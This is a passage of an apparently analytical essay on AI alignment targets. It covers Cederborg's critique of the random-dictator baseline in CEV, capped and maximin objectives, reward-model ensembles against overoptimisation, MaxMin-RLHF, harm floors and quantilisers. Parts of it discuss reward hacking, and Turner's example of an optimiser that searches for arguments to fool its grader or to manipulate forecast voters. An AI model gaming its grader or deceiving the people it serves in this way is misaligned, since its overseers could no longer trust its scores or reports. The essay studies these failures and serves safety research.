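Almost nobody would create a hell for everyone else on impulse, but the parliament counts what people would want after reflection. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes their mind. If all hostility depended on ignorance or poor reasoning, extrapolation would remove it. Cederborg doubts that it all does, because many people have believed as a matter of principle that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a principle may survive better information. There is little evidence for either view, because nobody has yet carried out this extrapolation on a real person.

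Experiments show that milder forms of ill will exist. In Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box*, a researcher describes his or her team's study of decisions about extra money for other people. In one condition, groups of 49 decided by majority vote. In another, the members knew that one of them, chosen at random, would decide. People behaved more enviously under majority voting, even though they were in a group in both conditions. If anything, this favours a random dictator over majority vote. We can infer little from it about Cederborg's fanatics, because grudging a stranger some extra money is very different from wanting them tortured.

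The formula makes it hard to rely on such people being rare. If one person in a million wanted to inflict the worst possible harm after full reflection, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, and they would be at the threshold when *h* = 1,000,000.

### Taking chance out of the baseline

If the delegates knew that the largest bloc would win, a tiny group of fanatics would have no influence. But as Cederborg points out, this brings back the problem of the solid majority.

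A designer could look for a rule in between, such as one that makes each side's chance of winning proportional to the cube of its share of the votes. A minority of 49 per cent would then have a 47 per cent chance, so the majority would still need to bargain. A group of 1 per cent would have a chance of about one in a million, and everyone else would give up everything only if *h* exceeded about 970,000, rather than 99. This is a large improvement for a modest change, but a more powerful optimiser might still exceed the new limit.

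### Allowing only improvements for everyone

Another repair keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for options that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This rules out punishing people against their will. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg replies that no option qualifies in a large group, because whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, someone will be worse off.

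His claim about doing nothing depends on the baseline. Compared with a world without the AI, an AI that does nothing makes nobody worse off, or better off. A simple calculation supports his claim about actions that would help. Suppose a plan has a one in a million chance of making any given person worse off, independently for each of 8 billion people. The chance that it harms nobody is then about 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴. The AI could compensate many of the losers, but not a fanatic who regards any improvement in a heretic's life as a wrong. Under this rule, one such fanatic could veto every plan that helped a heretic.

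### Ignoring hostile preferences

The economist John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should leave antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice out of the sum. If the parliament did the same, Bill's delegate could still ask for food, freedom and a share of the galaxies, but not for anybody's suffering. In the formula, *h* would fall to 0 and Bill would get an ordinary share.

Somebody would have to decide which preferences are hostile. Many people want murderers to go to prison, and some want them to suffer there. An athlete who wants to win also wants the others to lose. A fanatic may sincerely see punishment as justice, so a test based on motives might fail to exclude the worst preference.

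Such a list would also weaken one of the reasons for proposing CEV. Arbital presents CEV as a procedure that people with different moral views can accept before anyone knows its result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment. To exclude some preferences, the designers must first settle part of the moral dispute. This may matter little when they exclude torture, which hardly anyone defends, but the problem grows with every disputed preference on the list.

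Arbital also describes a fallback in case most people turn out to be selfish enough to approve of enslaving artificial minds. The AI works out the CEV of everyone. It then works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, which can only approve or reject the first result. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. If the contributors' CEV also rejects the second result, the AI shuts down. The fallback would probably exclude Bill's wish to make others suffer. But it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, and it depends on predicting how billions of people would behave with absolute power.

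### A say over preferences about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests restricting which preferences the AI takes into account. A preference about Steve would count only if it expressed concern for his well-being or Steve approved of counting it, and the same rule would protect everyone else. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then have no effect on the vote, so his delegate would have no reason to make concessions to get them to drop it.

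This is more principled than a list of forbidden motives, because the person affected decides. It also resembles the private choices in Sen's theorem, and it avoids the contradiction Sen found by disregarding some of what people want. But the rule has gaps:

- An inquisitor who wants to burn Steve to save his soul is, by his own account, concerned for Steve's well-being. Somebody has to define well-being before the rule can exclude him.
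- A victim's wish to see an attacker in prison is a preference about the attacker, who won't approve of it. The AI could still prevent attacks, because the wish not to be attacked is about the victim, but it would have to ignore most demands for punishment.
- The fanatics might want the AI to create new minds and hurt them. Unless the new minds also had a say, the rule would not clearly protect them.

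Cederborg presents the rule as a starting point and says that giving people this kind of say is necessary for safety but far from sufficient. Of the four repairs, the rule most directly removes the fanatics' advantage without leaving a majority free to persecute others or letting one person block everything, but its success depends on definitions that nobody has written yet.

### Yudkowsky's concession and other replies

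In his note on Arbital, Yudkowsky gives up the random-dictator baseline, calling Cederborg's point "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from it. He doesn't propose a new baseline. He says that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, though he thinks humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't have tried anyway.

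Some critics question whether the analysis matters. One commenter on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* argues that nobody should ever build an AI that acts on its own goals, and would keep powerful systems in secure laboratories. Cederborg replies that somebody might build one anyway, and that pointing out a flaw in its goal could help stop them. Another commenter expects governments and armed forces to be extremely reluctant to hand over power irreversibly, or to compromise their own values to accommodate other people's. That seems plausible, and it makes a parliament of all humanity an unlikely first choice. Cederborg thinks publicising the flaw has removed most of the danger from this particular proposal.

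A third commenter would avoid the parliament by extrapolating one person, or a small group, who wants everyone's values satisfied. But this person would still have to decide how to settle other people's disagreements. Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that intelligence alone can't find the right method, because there is no pre-existing group will to discover. A well-meaning person could still choose the parliament with its random-dictator baseline. This reply is sound but incomplete, because a wise and kind person would presumably see what the parliament would do and reject it.

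### Does any AI that serves a group have this defect?

Cederborg sees the parliament as one case of a general problem. He argues that any AI that does what a group wants will adopt preferences about each member, and that no ordinary member will have a meaningful say in which preferences it adopts. He thinks this also explains why a narrow majority can persecute a minority, and why Bob, who values exactly one option, can defeat billions of people under variance normalisation.

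Cederborg supports this with the case of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else would like Dave to become a person who doesn't. The AI could change him without side effects, and nobody has any preference about autonomy or about following the group's will. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that the group wants the habit to stop. If the AI leaves Dave alone, it isn't doing what the group wants, and if it changes him, it denies him a say over preferences about himself. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both serve a group's wishes and give every member that say.

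The conclusion follows, but mostly from how Cederborg defines serving a group. In the example, nobody wants a rule that people be left alone, but many real groups have such rules because their members want them. If everyone in Dave's group had agreed beforehand that nobody may alter anyone else's personality, an AI that left him alone would be doing what the group wanted in the ordinary sense. The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but not that they would conflict badly among real people.

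Cederborg's next step is weaker. He argues that if Steve has no influence over what the AI wants for him, Steve has no reason to expect it to want to help rather than hurt him. He compares Steve to one of a person's cells. Someone who wanted to upload their mind to a computer might be content for all their cells to die, and Cederborg sees no more reason to expect that what a group wants will be good for its members. But a group's objective is built from its members' wishes, while a person's wishes aren't built from wishes held by cells, and under most rules an option's score rises when a member likes it more. Steve's own vote hardly counts among billions, but his family and friends also vote, and most strangers would probably rather he did well than badly. This gives him some reason to expect help, though it doesn't guarantee his safety.

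Some faults in a collective objective would remain even if people had a say over preferences that concern them. A utility monster may want only resources and have no preference about Steve, but maximising the sum of utilities would still give it his share. Cederborg's rule would let Steve stop anyone's wish to hurt him from counting, but the monster would still get his food.

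## Caps, floors and ties

A utility monster can take everyone's food because the objective doesn't limit how much its utility can add to the sum. A designer could cap what any one person adds, or rank outcomes by how well the worst-off person fares. Either rule stops a being from winning just because its gains are huge. But with enough options, a cap can leave the decision to a tie-break, and ranking by the worst-off can give everything to someone who hardly benefits.

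### Capped utilities

Suppose the objective adds up the utilities of Ana, Ben and Carla but counts nobody's utility above 10.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Carla | Plain sum | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 500 | 520 | 30 |
| C | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 30 |
| D | 9 | 600 | 600 | 1,209 | 29 |

The cap works as intended on plan B, which gains no advantage from Carla's 500. But plans A, B and C tie, although everyone is far better off under C. If the software keeps the first plan it finds, the result depends on the search order. If it keeps the cheapest, it probably chooses A. If it lets its owner pick, the owner controls everything that happens above 10. Plan D loses to all three because Ana is one point short.

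A council would rarely meet this problem. Suppose a random plan has a 1 per cent chance of bringing any given person to the cap, independently of the others. Then one plan in a million brings all three people there, and a ballot with three plans almost never includes one. Below the cap, the objective is an ordinary sum. A search through a billion plans, however, finds about 1,000 that tie for the highest possible score, and the objective cannot rank them. With 10,000 residents and independent chances, no search would find such a plan, so in a large population the ties appear only if the optimiser can bring everyone to the cap at once, for example by making the whole town rich.

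How much this matters depends on how high the cap is. If 10 stands for an excellent life, indifference above it may be tolerable. The cap could also help Dev, whom this objective leaves out, because once the other three reach it, taking his last resources no longer raises the score. Leaving them with him doesn't raise it either, so whether he keeps them also depends on the tie-break.

A designer could avoid exact ties by making recorded utility flatten gradually, for instance by recording 10(1 − e^(−*u*/10)) for a true utility of *u*. The scores then differ only slightly. Raising Ana's true utility from 100 to 400 adds less than 0.0005 to the score, so an error of 0.001 in anybody's record would outweigh that gain.

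### Priority to the worst-off

Maximin ranks outcomes by the lowest utility in each, which is why the town chose the bus service. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. If everyone starts at a similar level, both rules protect the 49 people in Cederborg's example, because a plan that takes 100 from each of them would greatly reduce the lowest utility.

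Maximin goes wrong when someone is badly off and hard to help. Suppose Carla has an illness that medicine can barely relieve. With *x* units of resources, her utility is 2 − 1,000/(1,000 + *x*), so it starts at 1 and approaches 2 without reaching it. Ana and Ben start at 5 and gain 1 from every unit. Carla will always be the worst off, so maximin gives her the whole budget, however large it is.

| Budget | Carla's utility | What Ana and Ben each forgo |
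|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 500 |
| 1 million | 1.999 | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.999999 | 500 million |

Carla at least gets half a point when the budget is small, but when it is large, nearly all the money goes on improvements she would not notice. The rule is the same in each row, and the result gets worse because the optimiser can do more.

Leximin helps only if Carla's utility has a ceiling that she can reach. If medicine could bring her to 2 and no further, leximin would require spending the rest on Ana and Ben, while maximin would rank all outcomes for them equally. If an optimiser can always find another tiny improvement for Carla, it never reaches the tie at which leximin's ranking depends on anyone else's utility.

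A milder form of priority may not be enough. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places maximin at one end of a family of rules called generalised means. Each rule raises each person's utility to a power *p*, takes the average, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. For utilities of 1 and 9, the result is the ordinary average of 5 at *p* = 1, 3 in the limit as *p* approaches 0, and 1.8 at *p* = −1. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches 1, the lower utility. The next table applies these rules to Carla's case.

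| *p* | Carla's share of 1 million | Carla's share of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same choice as the sum) | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (same choice as the product) | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| −1 | 89% | 89% |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 100% | 100% |

At *p* = −1, the value of another unit to Ana or Ben falls as they get richer, at the same rate as its value to Carla falls as she gets more treatment, so her share stays at 89 per cent. A designer who picked *p* = −1 as a moderate compromise would have to know how quickly extra treatment loses value for Carla's illness to foresee this outcome.

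Maximin also selects for errors about people, as the optimiser's curse selects for errors about options. If 10,000 residents are equally well off and their records have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest record is on average 3.85 standard deviations too low. The planner then spends the budget on the person whose welfare is most underestimated. Measuring that person again would help, unless they were deliberately exaggerating their hardship.

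Hostile preferences also still have some effect under maximin. Suppose Bill's utility is 0 while 99 other people each have 10, and Bill gains 1 for every 4 that each of them loses. Maximin lowers all 99 to 2 in order to raise Bill to 2. It stops there because any more harm would make them the worst-off. This limit is an advantage over a majority vote, but how much harm it allows depends on how miserable Bill is when other people are happy.

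### Why ties matter more under search

Even without caps, a longer search tends to bring the highest scores closer together. Suppose *n* options have independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a score exceeds *t* is roughly e^(−*t*²/2). Near the top, where *t* is about √(2 ln *n*), increasing *t* by a small amount *d* divides that chance by about e^(*td*). The amounts by which scores exceed *t* therefore roughly follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/*t*, so the winner's average lead over the runner-up is also about 1/*t*. For a standard deviation of σ, the average lead is about σ/√(2 ln *n*).

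| Number of options | σ/√(2 ln *n*) | Actual average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67σ | 0.85σ |
| 1,000 | 0.27σ | 0.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19σ | 0.20σ |

As the number of options grows, the winner's lead over the runner-up shrinks slowly, but more options score close to the top. With a million options, about nine others score within half a standard deviation of the winner.

These options can have almost equal scores but affect people very differently. In a town of 10,000 people with unrelated tastes, if individual utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the plans' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.01. The best of a million plans then leads the runner-up by about 0.002 per person, or 20 points in the unweighted total. A typical resident's utility differs by about 1.1 between the two plans, more than 500 times the average lead. If the planner gave the residents of one district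 of 1,000 people 1.5 times the weight, the gap between the two plans' totals would typically change by nearly 20 points, so a modest change in the weights could easily change which plan wins.

Someone who accepts the sum as the standard has no reason to mind which leading plan is chosen, because they all score nearly the same. The residents who object are those who lose a great deal because of a rounding rule or the order of a list. Their objection is strongest where the close options treat some people terribly, though nothing in the calculation makes that likely.

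The winner's average lead over the runner-up also depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average lead is 10/(*n* + 1), which falls from 2.5 with three options to 0.00001 with a million. If the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³, the lead grows with the number of options, from about 4.5 with a thousand to about 45 with a million. The winner is clear under this heavy-tailed distribution, but it may have won because of one enormous error.

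### Rules that cannot name a single winner

Some ties are unavoidable. A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike and neutral if it treats all options alike. Suppose Ana prefers the park to the clinic and Dev prefers the clinic to the park. If they exchange preferences, an anonymous rule must return the same winner. But the exchange also amounts to swapping the names of the two projects, so a neutral rule must return the other one. No single winner can meet both requirements, so a rule that is both anonymous and neutral must leave a tie. The same reasoning applies whenever voters split evenly between two options, and to the three-way circle that Condorcet noticed.

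The town could break a tie by giving the chair a casting vote, which gives one voter extra power, or by choosing whichever project comes first on the list, which favours one option. A lottery treats all voters and projects alike, but the rule then produces probabilities instead of a single winner.

Exact ties are rare in a large electorate. If 8 billion people voted at random between two options, the chance of a tie would be about one in 112,000, and real votes are seldom so evenly balanced. A system that held a million such random votes would still produce about nine ties, and whoever wrote the tie-break rule would decide their outcomes.

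Software can also break ties by accident. An and Du describe auction neural networks whose structure makes them treat all bidders alike. Networks without this structure must learn equal treatment from examples, and their results may depend on who a bidder is. A slight dependence would hardly matter when one option is far ahead, but it could decide the outcome when the leaders are close.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

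Developers of language models have tested something like maximin on reward models. They train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores for each answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean to penalise disagreement.

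Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and give another answer 3 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.4 against 3, because of a single high score that may be a mistake. The second has the higher minimum, 3 against 2. It also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, with 3 against −0.5.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 pairs of answers, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model by best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 samples, and separately by reinforcement learning.

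In the best-of-*n* tests with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles achieved final gold scores up to about 30 per cent higher than the average single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, maximising the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold score, but maximising the minimum or penalising disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two methods reduced the decline in the gold score but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final score.

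Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less benefit from caution. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch, then turned each into five reward models. They could therefore build an ensemble from reward models based on different language models, or from reward models based on the same one, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

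In a Reddit summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting model 85.3 per cent of the time when selection used a single reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of reward models with a shared origin and 90 per cent for one with separate origins, both using the mean score. Using the minimum score was worse overall, although it did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on this task. The method of combining scores generally made little difference, so it mattered more that the models made different mistakes.

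None of the ensembles removed errors that all their members shared. About 8 per cent of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of the model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

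Taking the minimum score from several reward models gives much less protection if the models share even a few errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five models wrongly gives a high score to one bad answer in 1,000. Among a million bad answers, each model scores 1,000 too highly. If the models err independently, practically no bad answer gets a high score from all five. But if all five share just one in a hundred of their errors, ten bad answers still get a high minimum score, and an optimiser can find them.

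Later work also found that ensembles help. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with a single reward model and got similar improvements from three separate models and from one model with three outputs.

These reward models are only analogous to voters, because they all estimate the same thing, so a low score from one is evidence that the others are wrong. But when Dev gives a plan a low score, Ana may still be right about what it does for her. The experiments therefore concern measurement error and provide no evidence that maximin is a fair way to settle conflicts between people.

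### Separate rewards for separate groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes the minimum reward across groups of raters. The method starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the group whose model best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each model to the raters in its group, and repeats the assignment and refitting until the groups stop changing. Developers then train the language model to maximise expected reward for the group where it is currently lowest, subject to a KL penalty.

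In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 per cent of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with a positive tone and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and short. The conflict was easy to settle because each group was largely indifferent to what the other wanted.

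A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When that group was outnumbered two to one, the figure fell to 49 per cent, and at ten to one it fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. For one pair of groups at ten to one, the minority preferred the single-reward model's answers 45 per cent of the time and the new method's 60 per cent of the time, and the majority did no worse under the new method.

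That comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the separate reward models appear to have learned from two groups of equal size. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal groups, the method raised the same group's result from 52 to 60 per cent, and those of the corresponding groups in two other pairs by 2 to 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

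*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method still treats a minority fairly when very few raters belong to it. Developers have little data on such a group's preferences, so they may end up protecting a poor estimate of what it wants. The paper proposes using everybody's data to learn what the groups have in common. In a controlled experiment, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that separate rewards narrowed the gap between groups.

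Maximising the lowest group's reward, unlike maximising the average, depends on where each group's scale has its zero. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score in a group's reward model doesn't change the choices it predicts. But it could change which group has the lowest reward, and so which group the training serves. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed this problem in their ensembles and fixed it by training each model so that the two scores in a comparison sum to nearly zero. That convention is harmless when the models estimate the same quantity, but when they represent different groups of people, it amounts to an interpersonal comparison of welfare levels, which needs justification.

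### Floors under a sum

A designer can maximise the sum of utilities while requiring that nobody fall below a chosen floor, instead of ranking outcomes by the lowest utility. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how such floors affect a model that answers many questions with two possible answers.

The analysis describes every answer by a fixed list of features and assumes that each person's utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of those features. A person's welfare is their average gain in utility compared with settling every question by coin toss. The model's impact is the average change in each feature against the same baseline, so each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these changes. The possible impacts form a flat-sided solid, so maximising total welfare is a linear programme, which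 means finding the highest value of a weighted sum within flat boundaries. Such a problem always has a solution at a corner, where the model gives the same answer to a question every time unless the two answers are equivalent.

Suppose a model faces two equally common questions. On question 1, Ana's preferred answer gives her 6 more than the alternative and Dev 4 less. On question 2, her preferred answer gives her 8 more and Dev 6 less. The table shows the best corner for different weights on Dev, with Ana's weight fixed at 1.

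| Weight on Dev | Answers chosen | Ana | Dev | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.33 | Ana's to both | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 1.33 to 1.5 | Ana's to question 1, Dev's to question 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Above 1.5 | Dev's to both | −3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

The outcome jumps from one corner to another as the weight changes. Increasing Dev's weight from 1.3 to 1.4 changes every answer to question 2.

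Suppose the designer weights Ana and Dev equally but requires that Dev's welfare be at least 0. The best model always gives Ana's answer to question 1 and gives her answer to question 2 one time in six. Dev then has 0 and Ana has 0.17. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like extra weight on the people it protects, and here it raises Dev's weight to 1.33. At that weight the two answers to question 2 tie, and only the floor determines how often the model gives each. To produce this compromise with a weight instead of a floor, the designer would also need a rule for mixing tied answers.

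The extra weight is also the amount by which the total falls for each point added to Dev's floor. Here it is 0.33, and it rises as the floor gets higher. The highest floor that both people can meet is 0.07, which gives the maximin outcome. *MPO* (2025) describes the same connection in language-model training, where maximising the lowest reward is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum whose weights make its highest achievable value as small as possible. When several outcomes share the maximin value, Wojtowicz and colleagues choose the one with the highest total. If treatment could do no more for Carla, this rule would direct the remaining budget to Ana and Ben.

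### Harm floors in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to people's choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems (whom a vehicle should spare) and answers from language models. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, then calculated what different rules would do.

In the language-model data, which covered 2,387 people, maximising total welfare left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. So did standard training and a rule that follows a randomly chosen person. A floor prevented this, but the higher the floor, the more average welfare fell. Most of this loss came from protecting the few people who would otherwise have been below the floor.

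People disagreed more in some of the four settings than in others. In the kidney and food data, they mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much each mattered. In the trolley data and the fourth setting, many people wanted opposite things. Following a randomly chosen person lost 16 per cent of the best achievable total in the kidney data and 42 per cent in the trolley data. The losses in the food data and the fourth setting fell between these.

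The assumption of linear utilities held up fairly well. A more flexible formula predicted choices better on every measure only in the kidney data, where using the linear one would have reduced total welfare by about 1 per cent. The estimates for individuals are less reliable. Wojtowicz and colleagues split everyone's choices into two random halves and used each half to calculate how much each person's participation affected every other person. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.90 in the kidney data, 0.39 in the language-model data and only 0.08 in the trolley data. A floor gives extra weight to whoever appears worst off, so some of the people for whom it sacrifices total welfare may just have inaccurate records.

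A guarantee that welfare will be no worse than under random choice is more reassuring when the system is a chatbot than when it acts in the world. If a powerful system chose its actions at random, the results might be terrible, so a guarantee to do no worse would offer little protection.

Individual floors can also give one person a veto. If Bill's preferences are the exact reverse of everybody else's, and he must do at least as well as under coin tosses, nobody else can do better than under coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider letting each person lose up to 5 per cent of the most they could gain. Even then, everyone else could get at most 5 per cent of their own possible gain.

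A floor under a group's average would weaken the veto and reduce independent errors, but it would let the model sacrifice individual members. Another option in the paper requires people to accept a loss if the gain to society is large enough. In a population of 100, Bill would lose his veto if the rule gave the average gain slightly more weight than his own loss. The same rule would make Dev bear a loss whenever the others gained enough from it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such settings concentrate power in whoever chooses them, and they leave open who that should be.

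## Whether the optimiser must go to the extreme

Caps, floors and bargaining rules change what the optimiser maximises, but it still searches for the highest score. Others respond to the amplification argument without changing the objective. They deny that a powerful AI would have to push the objective to its extreme, or that the extreme would be bad.

### Picking at random from the top 1 per cent

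In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design called a quantiliser. It starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

The quantiliser only takes actions in the top fraction, each 1/*q* times as often as γ does. Its expected harm is therefore 1/*q* times the part of γ's expected harm that comes from those actions. If no action does less than zero harm, that part can't exceed γ's total expected harm, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times γ's. At *q* = 0.01, the limit is 100 times γ's. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, quantilising is the best strategy among those that keep expected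 harm within this limit.

In the opening example, one plan in a million is horrible, and the rule ranks every horrible plan above all the others. Suppose also that the other plans' true averages and errors each have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the shared-error case.

| *q* | Average true gain from the other plans | Chance of a horrible plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
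| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.48 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.56 | 1 in 100 |

A maximiser that searched a million plans would gain about 0.69 if it found no horrible one, but it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one. With each row of the table, the risk rises tenfold and the benefit rises by a smaller amount than before. If a horrible plan loses 1,000 points, *q* = 0.01 is the best setting shown, with a net gain of about 0.28. If it loses 100,000, it is best not to select at all.

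The proof does not depend on why a plan is harmful, so the limit covers faults in the rule as well as measurement errors. It also holds for each person's losses separately. The designers need to trust the set of actions the method draws from as a whole, but not any particular action. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

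Best-of-*n* sampling has the same kind of limit. An answer can win only if it is among the *n* samples, so its probability rises at most *n*-fold. With normally distributed scores, the best of 100 samples averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A random pick from the top 1 per cent has the same limit on harm and averages 2.67.

A KL penalty has no such limit. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, training raised the probability of outputs that score above a million ten-million-fold, from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, and the divergence hardly changed. A 0.01-quantiliser can't raise any output's probability more than a hundredfold. The difference may matter more in future. Kwa and colleagues warn that later sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, though the reward models they measured seemed not to.

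### Where the limit on harm gives way

MIRI acknowledges that a quantiliser depends strongly on the choice of γ, the base distribution it samples from. If 2 per cent of the policies that governments adopt sacrifice a minority, and the rule ranks those policies highest, a 0.01-quantiliser that starts from governments' choices picks one of them every time. A rule such as majority voting can favour both outcomes that people almost never bring about and ordinary injustice, and quantilising gives good protection against the first but little against the second.

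A quantiliser also does badly when it makes many choices in a row. Suppose a disaster requires three actions, each of which a person would choose one time in 100, so that a person would cause it one time in a million. If those actions score highest, a 0.01-quantiliser that chooses each action separately takes all three every time. If it chose whole sequences of actions, it would take this one no more than one time in 10,000. But that would require a trusted distribution over whole sequences, and nobody has one for a system that plans the future of a society.

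The proof also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Suppose one action in 100 does 1,000 points of harm that the objective doesn't record, and another one in 100 does 1,000 points of unrecorded good. The average hidden effect under γ is zero, but a quantiliser that happens to rank the harmful action highest does 1,000 points of harm. If hidden effects can be enormous in both directions, only imitating γ keeps a guarantee.

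### Good enough is not the same as mild

A simpler idea is to give the AI a goal it can finish. Arbital's *Mild optimization* discusses an AI whose utility is 1 if it has painted at least one car pink and 0 otherwise. Its utility can't exceed 1, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still has a higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 chance, so the AI may use everything it can reach to make success slightly more likely. A cap on everyone's utility has the same weakness. An optimiser that could bring the whole town to 10 with a probability of 0.999 would still spend the rest of the budget trying to raise that probability to 1.

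The designers could tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. This rule permits extreme plans as well as mild ones, and building a second AI that maximises might be an easy way to satisfy it. A quantiliser is less likely to build one, because people rarely do so when they want a car painted, so γ gives the plan a very low probability. Arbital describes this as the quantiliser's main advantage over the 95 per cent rule. However, a quantiliser will also tend to miss good outcomes that are very unlikely as things stand.

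### Turner's case against maximising a grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to designing an AI to look for the plan a grader scores highest. He compares two children. One wants to work hard, and the other wants his mother to judge that he works hard. They behave alike while they are young, but then the second child notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, favours plans that involve the gym, so he spends more time there. A much cleverer version of him would look for an argument that made her give the highest possible mark to anything.

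Turner thinks this would happen even with simple goals, such as making diamonds or planting flowers, because the grader has to be right about every plan the AI could think of, including those that would fool it. People, by contrast, normally think of a few plans, take the one that seems best, and avoid thoughts they expect to mislead them. On this view, the amplification argument applies to a design that nobody should build.

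The objection applies with some force to collective objectives. If the grader is a forecast of how billions of people would vote on a plan, a wide search will favour plans that would deceive or manipulate the voters in the forecast. Critics reply that some process must also generate the AI's few plans, and that whatever process gives an AI its values can give it slightly wrong ones. For example, a child who comes to love difficulty rather than learning may enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks. Turner answers that such imperfect values are much less dangerous than an imperfect grader, because the child isn't looking for flaws in them.

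Either way, Turner's argument concerns errors in the grade. An AI that sincerely valued satisfying majorities would hurt the minority without having to deceive the 51 per cent who would like to see them hurt. Considering only a few plans would make the AI less likely to find the most harmful one, but only if the process that proposes plans doesn't itself aim to please the majority.

### Competition between mild and strong optimisers

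Even if milder designs work, developers may not use them. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes how well a system does its tasks, how much it costs, and how soon somebody can build it. A safe AI that does worse on any of these may lose out to an unsafe one. In the table, a 0.01-quantiliser gains 0.38 where an unrestrained search gains 0.69, as long as the search finds nothing horrible. The difference is much larger if true values have heavy tails. Suppose a plan's value exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for any *x* above 1. The top 1 per cent of plans then averages about 7, and the best of a million averages about 135.

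Buyers would notice the higher performance at once, but the one-in-a-million disaster might not have happened yet, and might harm someone else when it did. If every developer would prefer all systems to be mild, an agreement with good inspection could remove the disadvantage of building a mild one. But a single capable developer outside the agreement could restore that disadvantage. This reply is a convincing reason to doubt that restraint will last without enforcement, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of quantilisers.

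### An optimiser that knows it may be wrong

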